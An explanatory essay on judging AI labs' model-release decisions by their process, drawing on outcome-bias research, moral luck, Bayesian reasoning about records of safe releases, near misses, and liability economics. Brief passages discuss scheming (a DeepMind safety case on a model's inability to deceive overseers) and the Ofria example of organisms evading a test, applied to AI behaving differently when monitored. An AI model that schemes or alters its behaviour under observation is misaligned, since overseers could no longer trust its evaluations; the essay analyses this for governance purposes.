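# Judging AI labs' safety decisions by process rather than by outcome

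## What it means to judge a decision by its process

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems, regularly have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, either to the public or for use inside the company. Some releases risk serious harm, because a capable model might help a criminal break into computer networks or might act against the wishes of the people running it. Most risky releases still end without a disaster, so outsiders cannot tell a careful lab from a lucky one by the outcome alone. Judging a release decision by its process means looking at how the lab reached it, rather than at what happened afterward. The distinction between process and outcome is much older than AI, and much of the thinking behind it concerns surgeons and drivers.

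The same release decision can lead to different outcomes. In a hypothetical case, a lab has finished a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The lab's testers spend three weeks trying to make the model help with an attack, and the safeguards stop nearly all of their attempts. The staff estimate a 2% chance that someone will use the model for a serious attack within a year, and they weigh that risk against the flaws that defenders will find and repair with the model's help. The chief executive reads the estimate and the objections to it, then approves the release. In one version, a criminal group gets past the safeguards in the fourth month and shuts down a chain of hospitals. In the other, the same group makes a mistake and gives up.

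The lab had the same evidence and made the same choice in both versions, and the hospitals stayed open in one of them because a criminal made a mistake. So the release was either reasonable in both versions or, if a 2% risk was too high, wrong in both.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision maker knew, or should have found out, when making it. Nextgov's *Good decision, bad outcome* (2022) presents the economist Richard Zeckhauser's view that it depends on how well people thought through the likelihoods and benefits of their alternatives, and whether they chose the one with the greatest predicted benefit. A good decision makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a bad decision can turn out fine, as when a drunk driver gets home without an accident. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the decision analyst Ward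 Edwards, who called a decision a bet whose evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

Without the words "or should have found out", a lab could protect itself by not looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two otherwise conscientious drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. Both drivers' brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Neither knew the brakes were faulty, but they could have found out. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that inquiry is an inseparable part of moral responsibility, which is why ignorance excuses neither driver. By the same reasoning, a lab that never tested its model for hacking ability cannot excuse itself by saying it had no evidence of that ability.

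Recent guidance for managers also distinguishes a decision from its result, though not always clearly. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transportation officials, says a good decision fits the facts, fits the organization's values, is practical (which includes good timing and acceptance by the people affected), and leaves room to change course. To fit the facts, the decision maker's assessment must be one that "accurately reflects how the world works", but an assessment can be accurate by luck. A better test for judging a lab fairly is whether its assessment followed from the evidence it had or could have obtained.

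None of this settles how much to blame a lab or what it owes the hospitals. Many philosophers accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Control Principle, that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Yet most people blame a murderer more than someone whose shot happened to miss, which conflicts with the principle. Michael Zimmerman responds by separating how much a person is responsible for from how responsible the person is. On that view, the lab in the first version is responsible for a hospital shutdown and may well have to pay for it, but it was no more careless than the other lab.

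Thomas Nagel distinguished luck in how things turn out from luck in the circumstances a person faces. Judging a decision by its process removes only the first kind. A lab whose models have all proved weak at hacking has never had to decide whether to delay a launch over a frightening test result. Even if all its decisions have been good, outsiders would not know how it would handle a hard one.

### What the lab knew and what outsiders know

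Outsiders rarely see everything the lab saw, which makes results tempting as evidence. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who holds it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. In the imagined release, it might include an engineer's warning that the testers had missed an obvious line of attack. Joint information is what both the decision maker and the later judge know, such as test results that the lab published. Judge information is what only the later judge knows, above all the result. It also includes any method of defeating the safeguards that somebody invents after the release, unless the lab should have thought of it.

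The outcome can be legitimate evidence of actor information, meaning what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey grant that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost may reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. Suppose outsiders know only that the lab's tests indicated either a 2% or a 20% chance of a serious attack, and they think the two equally likely. If an attack follows, the probability that the lab was looking at the 20% figure rises from 50% to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. If no attack follows, it falls only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.98), or about 45%. Outsiders therefore learn much more about what the lab probably knew from an attack than from the absence of one.

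Suppose the lab publishes its tests and outsiders are satisfied that the evidence supported the 2% figure. An attack should then not change their opinion of the decision, because they have no hidden figure left to infer from it. Counting the attack anyway would be outcome bias, which means rating a decision higher or lower because of its result when the result adds no relevant information. People do this readily, even when they think they shouldn't. Philosophers have a parallel account of moral luck, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the epistemic argument. On this account, we treat success as fallible evidence of what someone intended, and if we knew the intention fully, we would have no reason to treat successful and unsuccessful people differently.

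Outcomes can help outsiders judge a lab's decisions, although some management writers call outcomes irrelevant to decision quality. Baron and Hershey hold that results are most useful when the decision maker has a lot of private information, and especially when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the people judging. A lab with a product to sell fits that description well. Outsiders may be able to infer from a bad result what odds the lab was facing, but not how much it cared about hospitals compared with revenue.

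Results can also properly inform later decisions. Baron and Hershey give the example of a deck with an unknown share of red cards, where each draw gives the player information about the next. The lab in the first version should revise its 2% estimate before it releases a similar model, but that doesn't mean the original estimate was careless.

Disclosure therefore reduces the need to judge by results only to the extent that outsiders can believe it is complete. If a lab publishes its favorable tests but withholds the engineer's warning, the important part remains actor information. A lab that publishes nothing has little ground to complain when the public takes a disaster as a sign of recklessness, and it earns little credit for a year without a disaster.

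### Three meanings of "process"

Praise for a lab's "process" can mean that it followed its own rules, that it gathered and weighed the evidence well, or that the right people made the decision. The National Academies guide mixes these in one list of what derails decisions, which includes departing from an accepted process, leaving out important stakeholders, and failing to update when circumstances change. Anyone judging a lab has to assess the three separately, because a lab can meet one of these standards and fail another.

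A small example comes from October 2024, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, first reviewed how well it had followed its own safety policy. It found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. The delay broke a rule, but it does not mean that anyone weighed the evidence badly.

The opposite failure is more worrying. Suppose the lab in the imagined release requires fifty standard hacking tests before launch. The staff run all fifty on time, but with the model's internet access switched off. Customers will have it switched on, and nobody asks whether that matters before the responsible officer signs. The lab has followed its rules and the right person has decided, but the evidence has little bearing on the product. Or suppose the testers do excellent work and conclude that the model is safe enough, but a sales director launches it before the officer has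 seen their report. The evidence supported the decision to launch, but the director had no authority to make it.

The quality of a decision depends mainly on how the lab gathered and weighed evidence. Rules written before launch pressure begins help by making the lab harder to rush, and it also helps if the decision maker has the authority to refuse. But an outside check on whether the lab followed its rules cannot replace a check on its reasoning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a third-party review about once a year, which the company says will examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A clean result would show that Anthropic kept to its main procedural commitments, but not that a particular release was wise.

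Reasoning is also the hardest of these to see from outside, because a long document doesn't prove that anyone thought carefully. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that a well-made safety argument used to be decent evidence that its makers understood the system. They think this evidence is weakening, as labs work under time pressure and AI tools can produce coherent documents that nobody fully understands. They propose that decision makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They describe what such tests could look like but have not yet tried them on decision makers.

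### The steps of a release decision

A release decision usually starts from a safety framework the lab wrote long before, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a similar document. Both began as voluntary policies, but laws are now starting to cover some of the same issues, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Because frameworks change, anyone asking whether a lab followed its rules has to find the version in force at the time of the decision.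 According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), for example, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds.

The lab then tests the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on recent evaluations and expert assessments. By September 1 it had run more tests, and *Path to Astra* placed the model at Critical. Given suitable tools, a model at that level can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing it at every stage. Dated announcements like these let outsiders see part of what the lab believed while the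 outcome is still unknown.

The lab then chooses safeguards that match the test results, such as monitoring or limits on who gets access. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Safeguards Reports, which set out how the company will design strong protections and verify that they work. The public mostly sees this material in a system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the card for GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI rated three models High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. It said it was starting with a limited preview for trusted partners at the request of the US government.

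After testing a model and adding safeguards, a lab still has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A risk report is a lab's published argument about how much risk its models pose and whether that risk is justified. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally, whereas a system card accompanies a particular release. A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, wrote one to argue that a model lacked the ability to scheme, which means to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that when a deployment decision rests on a safety case, the organization that takes responsibility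 for the release should write it. The paper also recommends explicit descriptions of the system and of the setting in which people will use it, since outsiders otherwise have to piece these together from scattered papers.

On paper, approval comes after the safety argument has been made. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a governance role at the company. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar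 risks. The approval step produces a decision and internal criticism of the draft report. Anthropic sends that criticism to the board and the trust but commits to publishing only the report, so the objections that the decision makers overruled can remain unknown to outsiders.

Monitoring begins once the model is in use, and it leaves records of incidents and of changes to the safeguards. Anthropic promises that each risk report will cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous one. It also promises to review certain internal releases between reports, discussing how it made those decisions and whether they "appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". These should be assessed separately, because how the company decided bears on decision quality, while new information that nobody could have had at the time is judge information, which belongs in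 a fresh decision about whether to keep the model running.

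## How much a run of safe releases can show

A long run of releases without a disaster is better evidence of a lab's care than a single safe release. Outsiders can work out how much better with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose outsiders know that a lab is either careful, with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with each release, or reckless, with a 2% chance. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.) The outsiders think the two types equally likely, then watch the lab release 20 models without a catastrophe.

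If each release is safe with probability 0.999 at a careful lab and 0.98 at a reckless one, the probability of 20 safe releases in a row is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, for the careful lab and 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, for the reckless one. The first probability is about 1.5 times the second, so by Bayes' rule, a record of 20 safe releases raises the probability that a lab is careful from 50% to about 59%.

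More clean releases raise the probability that the lab is careful, but slowly. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.02. Multiplying the odds by 20, which would turn even odds into 95%, takes about 156 clean releases, or 13 years at one a month. A single catastrophe divides the odds by 20. If it came straight after the 20 clean releases, the probability would drop from 59% to about 7%.

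Waiting for a longer record is also dangerous, because a reckless lab has about a 96% chance of causing at least one catastrophe within 156 releases. Outsiders who judge only by results will therefore usually learn that a lab is reckless only when it causes a catastrophe.

### The rule of three

Outsiders don't know that a lab's risk per release is either 0.1% or 2%, but they can ask how high it could be without making a clean record very surprising. The usual 95% upper bound is the risk at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 20 releases, solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Twenty clean releases alone therefore cannot rule out a risk of one in eight per release.

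Doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n after n trials without the event. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of operations. They state the rule for more than 30 cases. With 20, it gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure. Outsiders would need about 3,000 clean releases to bring the bound down to 0.1%, the careful lab's risk.

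The upper bound on a risk can be much higher than the best estimate, though. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients (0.15%), and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had a reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. If doctors instead start by assuming that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the same 167 patients give an upper bound of 0.11% and a best estimate of 0.022%.

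When no events have occurred, the estimated risk depends heavily on what people believed beforehand. Winkler and colleagues show that even supposedly neutral starting assumptions can put the upper limit on the risk after 20 event-free trials anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty. For an AI lab, much of that information would have to come from its tests and safeguards, because a new kind of model has no long record like the old contrast agent's.

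Upper bounds are also a poor way to rank labs. The bound is about 45% for a lab with five clean releases and 14% for a lab with 20, but the difference reflects only how many models each has released. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can produce incoherent assessments.

### Near misses and who notices them

Near misses, events that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by luck, are more common than catastrophes, so outsiders can learn from them sooner. Suppose they occur in 2% of a careful lab's releases and 20% of a reckless lab's, and outsiders hear about all of them. The chance of 20 releases without a near miss is 0.668 for the careful lab and 0.012 for the reckless one. Such a run is about 58 times as likely from the careful lab, which makes it stronger evidence than 156 releases without a catastrophe.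 An outsider who first thought the lab equally likely to be careful or reckless would now be 98% confident that it is careful.

The weakness of counting near misses is that somebody has to notice them first, and a lab that is careless about releases may be careless about this too. It might keep few logs, or have nobody reading them. The table shows what happens if the careful lab notices all its near misses and the reckless lab notices only some.

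| Share of its near misses the reckless lab notices | Its chance of reporting none in 20 releases | Likelihood ratio in favor of "careful" | Probability of "careful", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% | 58 | 98% |
| Half | 12% | 5.5 | 85% |
| One in ten | 67% | 1.0 | 50% |
| One in twenty | 82% | 0.8 | 45% |

If the reckless lab notices a tenth of its near misses, both labs report them in 2% of releases and the count can't distinguish them. If it notices fewer, a record with no reported near misses becomes slight evidence of recklessness. Labs have overlooked their own failures before, so this is a practical danger.

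Outsiders need some idea of how good a lab is at noticing trouble. They could plant harmless test incidents and see how many the staff catch. They should also be wary of punishing a lab for each near miss it reports, because that would give it a reason to stop looking. For the same reason, reporting systems in other industries often protect the people who report.

The lab also has to decide in advance what counts as a near miss. After an accident, investigators search the past for warnings and usually find some, while similar events at luckier labs go unrecorded. A count of near misses made after the fact therefore mostly shows which lab had the accident.

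### What the arithmetic assumes

These calculations assume that every release carries the same risk, independent of the others, and that any harm is immediate and visible. None of these assumptions fits AI labs' releases well.

Releases from the same lab are rarely independent, because the lab reuses its tests, safeguards and staff. Suppose all 20 models rely on the same safeguard, which has a 2% chance of a fatal flaw at the reckless lab and a 0.1% chance at the careful lab. Such a flaw would cause a catastrophe on the first release, so once that release has gone well, the other 19 add no information. The whole run then gives a ratio of about 1.02, instead of the 1.5 that independent releases would give. Real releases probably fall between complete dependence and complete independence.

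Risk also changes as models become more capable. If only the last five of the 20 models were powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, only those five releases tested the lab's judgment about catastrophic risk. The ratio falls to 1.1, and the probability that the lab is careful is about 52%. When OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for hacking ability, the company's record with less capable models became a poorer guide to what might happen next. A lab can also become safer, and an old accident may then make it look worse than it now is.

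Some harms take a long time to appear. If a catastrophe would become apparent only a year after the release that caused it, a lab that releases one model a month has completed eight trials by its twentieth release. Eight clean releases give a ratio of about 1.2. Counting all 20 would treat the 12 most recent releases as safe before anyone could know.

Harm may also be hard to see, or it may happen before a release. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticizes the common approach of building a system, testing it, and then either releasing it or sending it back for more work. He argues that an advanced system could do damage during development, which a count of releases would leave out, and that its behavior in tests does not reliably predict its behavior afterward.

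One of Korzekwa's examples comes from a simulation of evolution run by the researcher Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his digital organisms from replicating faster. Ofria measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test and stop replicating during it, so they passed while replication rates in the main simulation kept rising. If an AI model similarly behaved differently when monitored, a lab could honestly report no failures. Korzekwa does not estimate how often failures stay hidden, so his examples give a reason to distrust a clean record but don't show how much to discount it.

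### Results as an incentive

Weak evidence can still be worth using. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries and must base pay on what both can observe. The worker dislikes risk, so pay that depends partly on luck has a cost. Holmström proved what economists now call the informativeness principle, which says that an additional signal can improve the contract if and only if it carries information about the worker's action that the existing signals do not. Even a very noisy signal that meets this condition has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use.

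Let a be the worker's action, x the result the employer already sees, and y the extra signal. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability f(x, y, a) splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a), which means that once the employer knows x, the action has no further effect on y. A lab's care affects the chance of a catastrophe, so outsiders who cannot see that care have a reason to count results.

Holmström acknowledges that the theorem doesn't show how much a signal is worth, but a formula in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), helps with that. In the lecture, a worker chooses between high and low effort, and the best contract raises or lowers pay from a flat rate according to 1 − L/H, where L and H are the probabilities of the observed result under low and high effort. For the two labs in the example, a clean release gives 1 − 0.98/0.999, or about 0.02,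 and a catastrophe gives 1 − 0.02/0.001, or −19. These numbers are not dollar amounts, because the formula also accounts for the worker's dislike of risk, but the second is about a thousand times the size of the first. The principle therefore supports very little reward for a safe release and an enormous penalty for a catastrophe.

Under the principle, as in Baron and Hershey's argument, results carry no weight once outsiders have a complete record of the lab's care. The size of a harm can also be irrelevant, even when the fact that it happened is not. Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance. Precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, so only the break-in itself is evidence about the precautions. By the same reasoning, outsiders shouldn't think worse of a lab because an attack closed ten hospitals instead of one, unless something the lab controlled,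 such as how fast it could withdraw the model, affected the scale.

Rewards and penalties of this kind work because people expect them, so imposing one doesn't require a verdict on what someone did. In Holmström's model, the employer links pay to results but already knows what effort the contract will induce, and so learns nothing new about effort from the result. A government could likewise fine every lab that causes a catastrophe, to keep labs careful, and still accept that a particular lab had made a reasonable decision.

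Holmström (1979) also considers gathering extra information only after a bad result, or at random. Investigating only catastrophes would miss the 67 reckless labs out of 100 that get through 20 releases safely, whereas random checks would catch some of them. If a check shows exactly what someone did, even a tiny chance of being checked can keep people careful, but only if the penalty can be very high. A high enough penalty is often impossible when the harm is large enough to bankrupt a lab.

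### Liability and its limit

Courts already take results into account when they make companies pay for harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares this with safety regulation, which constrains behavior directly. It gives four considerations for choosing between them: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

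The best argument for AI liability is that a lab usually knows more about its own models than a regulator does. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the regulator cannot tell firms apart and sets one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability lets each firm choose its precautions using what it knows about its own risk.

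Very large harms weaken this argument. In Shavell's model, the socially best spending on care, x, minimizes x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. The firm instead minimizes x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues and y is what the firm owns. The firm ignores any harm beyond its assets because it could never pay for that harm.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public $1 trillion, the lab could pay at most $50 billion, and there is a 50% chance that someone would sue. A precaution costing $1 billion would cut the risk from 2% to 0.1%. It would reduce expected harm by $19 billion, so it is well worth buying. But it would reduce the lab's expected payments by only $475 million, so a lab that cared only about money would not buy it.

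*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) makes the same point about an electric utility that owns $100 million in assets and is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant it should not build.

Insurance helps only partly. An insurer may charge a company less for taking precautions if it can check them, but if it can't, being insured may make the company less careful. Companies also have little reason to buy enough coverage. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else.

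Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, so the court has to examine how it behaved. Shavell finds that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees them from liability altogether. In the example, though, a negligence rule would raise the lab's saving only from $475 million to $500 million, which is still half the cost of the precaution.

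In Shavell's 1983 model, it is often best to use liability and regulation together. Regulation sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads companies with larger risks to do more. But when limited assets or a low chance of being sued weaken that threat enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. Shavell assumes that the regulator knows how risks vary across companies overall, which is optimistic for a new kind of AI model. Even so, his analysis gives a good reason to rely on lawsuits for modest harms that victims can trace to a lab, and on pre-release requirements for catastrophes.

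### Moral luck

Some philosophers give results a larger role than economists do. Bernard Williams imagined a version of the painter Gauguin who abandons his family to paint without knowing whether he has the talent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams held that only success could justify the choice, and only failure could show that it was unjustified. The justification therefore depends partly on luck. Williams counted only luck within the project itself, such as whether Gauguin turns out to be a great painter, and not an outside accident that stops him from painting.

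A safe release is a poor equivalent of Gauguin's success. A great painting is strong evidence of a rare gift, but a safe release is weak evidence that a lab was careful, because even the reckless lab avoids catastrophe in 98% of its releases. And if the hospitals stay open because a criminal made a mistake, that luck came from outside the lab's project, so even on Williams's view it would not justify the release.

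In a passage that the blog Sloww quotes, Thomas Nagel accepts that people can make one kind of assessment of a difficult choice in advance, but adds that "another kind must await the outcome". For a rare and very large harm, the later assessment may come too late to be useful. A regulator deciding whether to allow the next release has only the evidence available beforehand, and after a severe enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to hold the lab responsible.

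Results can still change what a lab ought to do. Williams described a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought the driver should feel more regret than a bystander would, and might want to compensate the family. Susan Wolf describes a virtue of taking responsibility for what one's actions cause, even beyond what justice requires. A lab whose model helped criminals close a chain of hospitals should likewise help repair the damage.

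Michael Moore argues that people who accept that it is right to blame oneself more after causing greater harm have no good reason to deny moral luck. If he is right, a lab whose release caused harm deserves more blame than a luckier one that approved the same release on the same evidence. But a regulator deciding whether to trust the two labs' next decisions has no reason to treat them differently.

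## How people judge decisions once they know the result

People who judge a lab's decisions after a catastrophe already know the result. Psychologists test for outcome bias by telling people everything the decision maker knew, varying only the result, and comparing their ratings of the decision.

### One operation, two results

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a list of medical cases. In one, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

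Each student read both versions, placed far apart in the list, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Across all the pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the decision higher when it succeeded 44% of the time, higher when it failed 9% of the time, and equally the rest of the time. In one pair, a physician ordered a worthless test, and on average the students rated that choice about the same whether or not the patient recovered.

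Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a decision's result should affect how it is judged. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, though the ratings of all four showed a bias.

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of the effect well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their main hypotheses, then repeated the bypass case with 692 adults online. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly before rating the decision. Both studies also included versions in which the patient, rather than the physician, chose the operation.

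| Who chose the operation | Study | Average rating if the patient lived | Average rating if he died | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Physician | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient | Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient | Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual ratings. In the replication, d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

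Even when the man died, the online participants on average leaned slightly toward approving the decision. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the experiments can't show whether survival raised the ratings or death lowered them. For AI labs, this leaves open whether people give lucky labs too much credit or unlucky labs too much blame.

Aiyer and colleagues found that people who said results definitely or probably should not count also rated the decision higher when the man lived (d = 0.64). But this group had only 44 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so their bias could be anywhere from small to very large.

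It is more surprising that only about 6% of the online participants said that results should not count, when nearly all of the students Baron and Hershey asked said so. Some of the online participants may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, such as the 8% risk of death, which certainly should count. But many probably meant what they said. An inquiry into a lab's decision therefore can't assume that the public accepts the distinction between a bad decision and a bad result, and may have to argue for it.

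### Ruling out reasonable explanations

People might sensibly count a patient's death against the physician, because the physician may have been a clumsy surgeon or known something that the description left out. Baron and Hershey designed their later experiments partly to rule out such explanations.

In one of these experiments, 40 people rated choices between gambles. They learned that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the person choosing had no extra information. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Because the result depended only on chance, it was not evidence of his skill, and participants had no good reason to change their opinion of the choice.

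Even the results of gambles that nobody took affected the participants' ratings. When the man chose the safe $200, they rated his decision 15.1 on average if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a lab that holds back a model could look wise if a competitor's similar model causes harm and timid if it doesn't, even though the lab had the same evidence in both cases.

In another medical experiment, Baron and Hershey told 29 people that the physician did not perform the operation, had no information that the participants lacked, and could not have found out more. Baron and Hershey also excluded ratings from anyone who thought results should count. The remaining bias was small, about 3 points on the 60-point scale. People also expected the unlucky physicians to be less competent in future, by about 3 points out of 100. Some of those who defended counting results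 treated luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome shows "the physician has good luck with his decisions".

In the last experiment, the evidence people had about a decision's quality pointed the opposite way from its result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that a red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a mystery deck with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew a red card from the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, switched and lost again.

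A red card is evidence that the mystery deck contains many red cards, so the winner had a reason to stay with it. The loser made the better decision because he or she had a reason to switch. Yet of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and only one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Like regulators, these students were deciding whom to trust with the next choice, and many trusted the classmate who had made the worse decision.

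The reason for this effect is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They asked 41 people to rate the importance of each argument and found some support for this when a physician chose the surgery, but not when the patient did. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read about a success were more likely to think that others would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, that belief explained only about 15% of the bias.

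Even if a lab publishes everything outsiders need to judge it fairly, outcome bias may still affect their judgment. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn in which people punished others for bad luck even though they could see exactly how much effort each person had made and how much luck was involved.

### Hindsight bias

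Outcome bias, a mistake about the quality of a decision, differs from hindsight bias, which is a mistake about probabilities. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975, in a study that Baron and Hershey describe. Participants read a scenario and estimated the chances of several outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them what had happened, then asked what probability they would have given without knowing, or what other people would have given. They gave the outcome they had been told about a higher probability than participants who hadn't been told.

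In the imagined release with a 2% risk of a serious attack, an outsider with hindsight bias might decide after the attack that the risk had obviously been 20%. Condemning the lab would be reasonable if the risk had been that high. The outsider could also show outcome bias, and Baron and Hershey warn that the two biases together could distort a judgment more than either alone.

The researchers kept hindsight bias out of their own experiments by telling participants the probabilities, such as the 8% risk of death. In real cases, the probabilities are rarely known. In an earlier study they mention, nurses read about a colleague's mistake, such as leaving a bed rail down. Nurses who learned of a bad result, such as the patient falling out of bed, judged that result more likely and the colleague more responsible. That could be hindsight bias, but a fall might also be evidence that the patient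 was restless and that the colleague should have noticed.

A dated risk estimate, written before the release, would help with hindsight bias because it shows what the lab believed. But knowing about the attack could still affect an outsider's opinion of whether the estimate was reasonable. The estimate also would not reduce outcome bias, which appeared in these experiments even when everyone knew the odds.

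### Near misses that look like successes

Outsiders could learn much more about a lab from near misses than from a run of safe releases, but only if they treat near misses as warnings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which luck prevented a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure.

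The ratings suggest that people gave the manager credit for luck. People who dismiss a near miss because it caused no harm ignore evidence about how the decision was made. In the earlier example of two labs, a near miss was ten times as likely after a release by the reckless lab as after one by the careful lab. An outsider who initially thought the lab was equally likely to be either one should be about 91% confident that it was reckless after hearing about one near miss.

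In further studies, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about a near miss then chose riskier options than people who didn't. Those who knew felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a lab's staff could take more risks after each near miss without changing the risk estimate in their documents.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more willing to take precautions. The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season,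 and drilling for oil in deep water.

On PreventionWeb, researchers call a near miss "resilient" if the escape makes the system look strong and "vulnerable" if it makes the system look weak. Visible damage can affect which way people see it. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports a hurricane experiment in which people who read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who read about none. Reading about a near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. The harmless escape made people more optimistic, which helped explain why they did less. Newswise reports similar effects among professional risk experts.

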